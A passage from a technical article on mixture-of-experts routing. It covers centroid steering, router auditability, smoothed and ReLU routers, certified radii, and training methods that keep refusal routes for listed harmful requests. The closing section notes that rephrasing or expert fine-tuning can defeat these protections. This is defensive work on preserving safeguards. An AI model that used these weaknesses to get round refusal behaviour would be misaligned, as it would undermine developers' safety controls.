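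Steering had larger effects. Moving every token's position towards the temporal expert's centroid raised the probability of temporal words by a median of 321 per cent over 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as the opening of a recipe. In one setting the probability rose from 0.17 to 0.49. This shows that steering towards the centroid is an effective way to change the model's output, but it is weaker evidence about when the router selects that expert on its own, because the intervention overrides the router.

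Ternovtsii and Bilak then steered a model with a linear router by adding a constant to one expert's logit. Geographic words became 293 per cent more likely, compared with 107 per cent for temporal words in the cosine model. Because the categories differ, the figures can't be used to rank the two routers, but they show that control does not require cosine routing. Cosine routing is claimed to be more transparent because an auditor can find the right expert from its weights, whereas the linear model needed test prompts. That advantage looks smaller than claimed, because a rank-one expert has the same readable output vector under either router, and the row of a linear router is also a vector that can be compared with others.

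These results come from models with at most 84 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. The linear checkpoint had a perplexity of 32.8 and the two cosine checkpoints had 33.9 and 34.6, although Ternovtsii and Bilak regard the routing types as equivalent in quality. The cosine checkpoint at 34.6 also routes each token three times per layer, which triples the number of decisions to verify.

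### Routers without jumps

Another group of designs removes the sudden change of output at a tie. Tran Huu and colleagues do this by letting an expert in gradually before it reaches the top $k$. Let $z_{[k]}$ be the lowest selected logit. An unselected expert within $\varepsilon$ of it also runs, and in the simplest version the software multiplies its exponentiated logit by

$$u = 1 - \frac{z_{[k]} - z_i}{\varepsilon}$$

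before computing the weights. The factor is zero at the edge of this band and one at the tie, where the two experts change places with equal weights. A further loss term, $\alpha\,\varepsilon\,(K - k^*)$, adjusts $\varepsilon$ during training. $K$ is the average number of experts that run and $k^*$ is a target, set half an expert above $k$. With top-2 selection, the router therefore runs about 25 per cent more experts.

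Smoothing lowered test perplexity from 35.5 to 34.4 on WikiText-103 and from 44.2 to 42.9 on a deliberately altered version of the text. The alterations raised perplexity by about a quarter with or without smoothing, so there is no sign that continuity made the model less sensitive to them. Tran Huu and colleagues also phased the smoothing out during training and used plain top-2 selection at the end. That model reached 34.6 on the unaltered text, so most of the gain came from easier training and remained after the router became discontinuous again.

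ReLU routing removes top-k selection. Each expert's weight is its logit if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the weight rises gradually from zero when an expert starts to run. This design, called ReMoE, is unrelated to the router fine-tuning method of the same name described earlier. It is easier to audit because whether an expert runs depends only on one inequality, $w_i \cdot h > 0$, and not on the other experts. For 60 experts, that means 60 inequalities instead of 224. The region where an expert runs is also always convex, so checking the corners of a box is safe again. In the running example, experts 1, 2 and 3 would run at (1.0, 0.8), and the nearest point where that set changes would be 0.8 away instead of 0.141.

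A drawback of ReLU routing is that it doesn't fix the number of experts per token, though a sparsity loss pushes that number down. According to Tran Huu and colleagues, converting an existing top-k model also requires training its router again from scratch, after an opening phase that takes nearly as much compute as training a dense model. In their tests on WikiText-103, ReLU routing reached a perplexity of 35.4, about the same as top-k.

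Soft mixing goes further by letting every expert contribute to each output. SMEAR merges the experts into one, and Soft MoE gives each expert blends of many tokens. This removes the discrete routing choices that could flip, but an auditor can no longer show that a particular expert had no part in an output. Tran Huu and colleagues note that both methods let a token's output depend on later tokens, which limits their use for generating text.

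### Why continuity does not give a useful radius

Continuity guarantees that a small enough change of input has a small effect on the output, but it does not determine how small the change must be. In the running example with constant expert outputs of 0.2, −2 and 1 for experts 1 to 3, the model answers "yes" if the sum is positive. The table follows a straight line from (1.0, 0.8) across the tie between experts 1 and 2, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for the smoothed router.

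| Hidden state | Distance from start | Output, plain top-2 | Output, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| (0.95, 0.85) | 0.071 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| (0.914, 0.886) | 0.121 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.141 | jumps from 0.64 to −0.37 | −0.19 |
| (0.85, 0.95) | 0.212 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Smoothing removes the jump, but the answer changes to "no" at a distance of 0.121 instead of 0.141. Expert 2 starts to lower the sum before the tie, where plain top-2 selection would still exclude it. Smoothing reduces exact stability more, since the set of experts that run now changes at 0.071.

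A certificate based on a Lipschitz constant would be even weaker. The smoothed output falls at a rate of 14.4 per unit of distance where expert 2 enters, so the constant must be at least that large. Dividing the starting value of 0.58 by 14.4 gives a radius of at most 0.04, a third of the true distance. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the slope is more than ten times steeper, so the radius shrinks accordingly. The training loss sets $\varepsilon$ to meet a computing budget and places no lower limit on it.

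Continuity also helps a verifier because it provides the finite Lipschitz constant that the earlier theorem on mixing a standard and a robust model assumes. Hard top-k selection cannot provide this constant. To get a useful certified radius, the developer would also have to limit how quickly experts enter the mixture as the input changes and how much the outputs of neighbouring experts differ.

### Holding chosen inputs to a reference route

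The least restrictive approach keeps the router's form and trains it to preserve certain routes. For example, a model might reliably refuse a list of harmful requests before a developer fine-tunes it for customer service. If the refusals depend on particular experts, the developer would like those requests to keep their old routes.

A natural method is to penalise changes in the router's softmax weights, as the fine-tuning method ReMoE did, but only for the listed requests. With $p_0$ for the original weights and $p$ for the new ones, the total loss is

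$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(h),\, p(h)\big).$$

This penalty encourages stable routes without enforcing them, and it doesn't measure whether routes change. At (0.91, 0.89) in the running example, experts 1 and 2 have logits of 1.82 and 1.78. If fine-tuning swaps them, the route changes, but the penalty is only 0.0005. If fine-tuning instead doubles the whole matrix, no route changes, but the penalty at (1.0, 0.8) is about 0.05, a hundred times as large.

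A penalty on the gaps matches the property better. For a reference route $S_0$ and a wanted distance $\rho$, it would be

$$\sum_{i \in S_0}\sum_{j \notin S_0} \max\big(0,\; \rho\,\|w_i - w_j\| - (w_i - w_j)\cdot h\big).$$

This is zero exactly when the hidden state still has its reference route and lies at least $\rho$ from every tie that could change that route. Training may not bring it to zero, but the developer can compute its final value for every token and layer to see where the property holds.

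The developer can also enforce the route during training. If the layers before a router stay frozen, the hidden states of the listed requests do not change, and each inequality is linear in the router's weights. After every update, the software can move the weights to the nearest values that satisfy all the inequalities. If the earlier layers are also trained, the hidden states change and the guarantee no longer holds.

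| Method | What holds afterwards for the listed requests |
|---|---|
| Freeze the router's matrix only | The inequalities stay the same, but hidden states can cross them |
| Penalise changes in softmax weights | Nothing is certain, since a small penalty allows flips |
| Penalise small gaps | The route and a distance $\rho$, wherever the final penalty is zero |
| Freeze the earlier layers and constrain the router | The route at that layer, under the same computing conditions |
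| Replay stored routes | The route, for texts the server recognises |

None of these methods covers a harmful request that is missing from the list. Rephrasing a request can move its hidden state at the router by far more than $\rho$. The routes of a prompt also do not determine the routes of the answer. If the developer fine-tunes the experts as well, the model may stop refusing even if the routes stay the same, because the same experts may compute something else. A developer who relies on this kind of training should therefore freeze the experts that the refusals depend on, or test the refusals again after every update.
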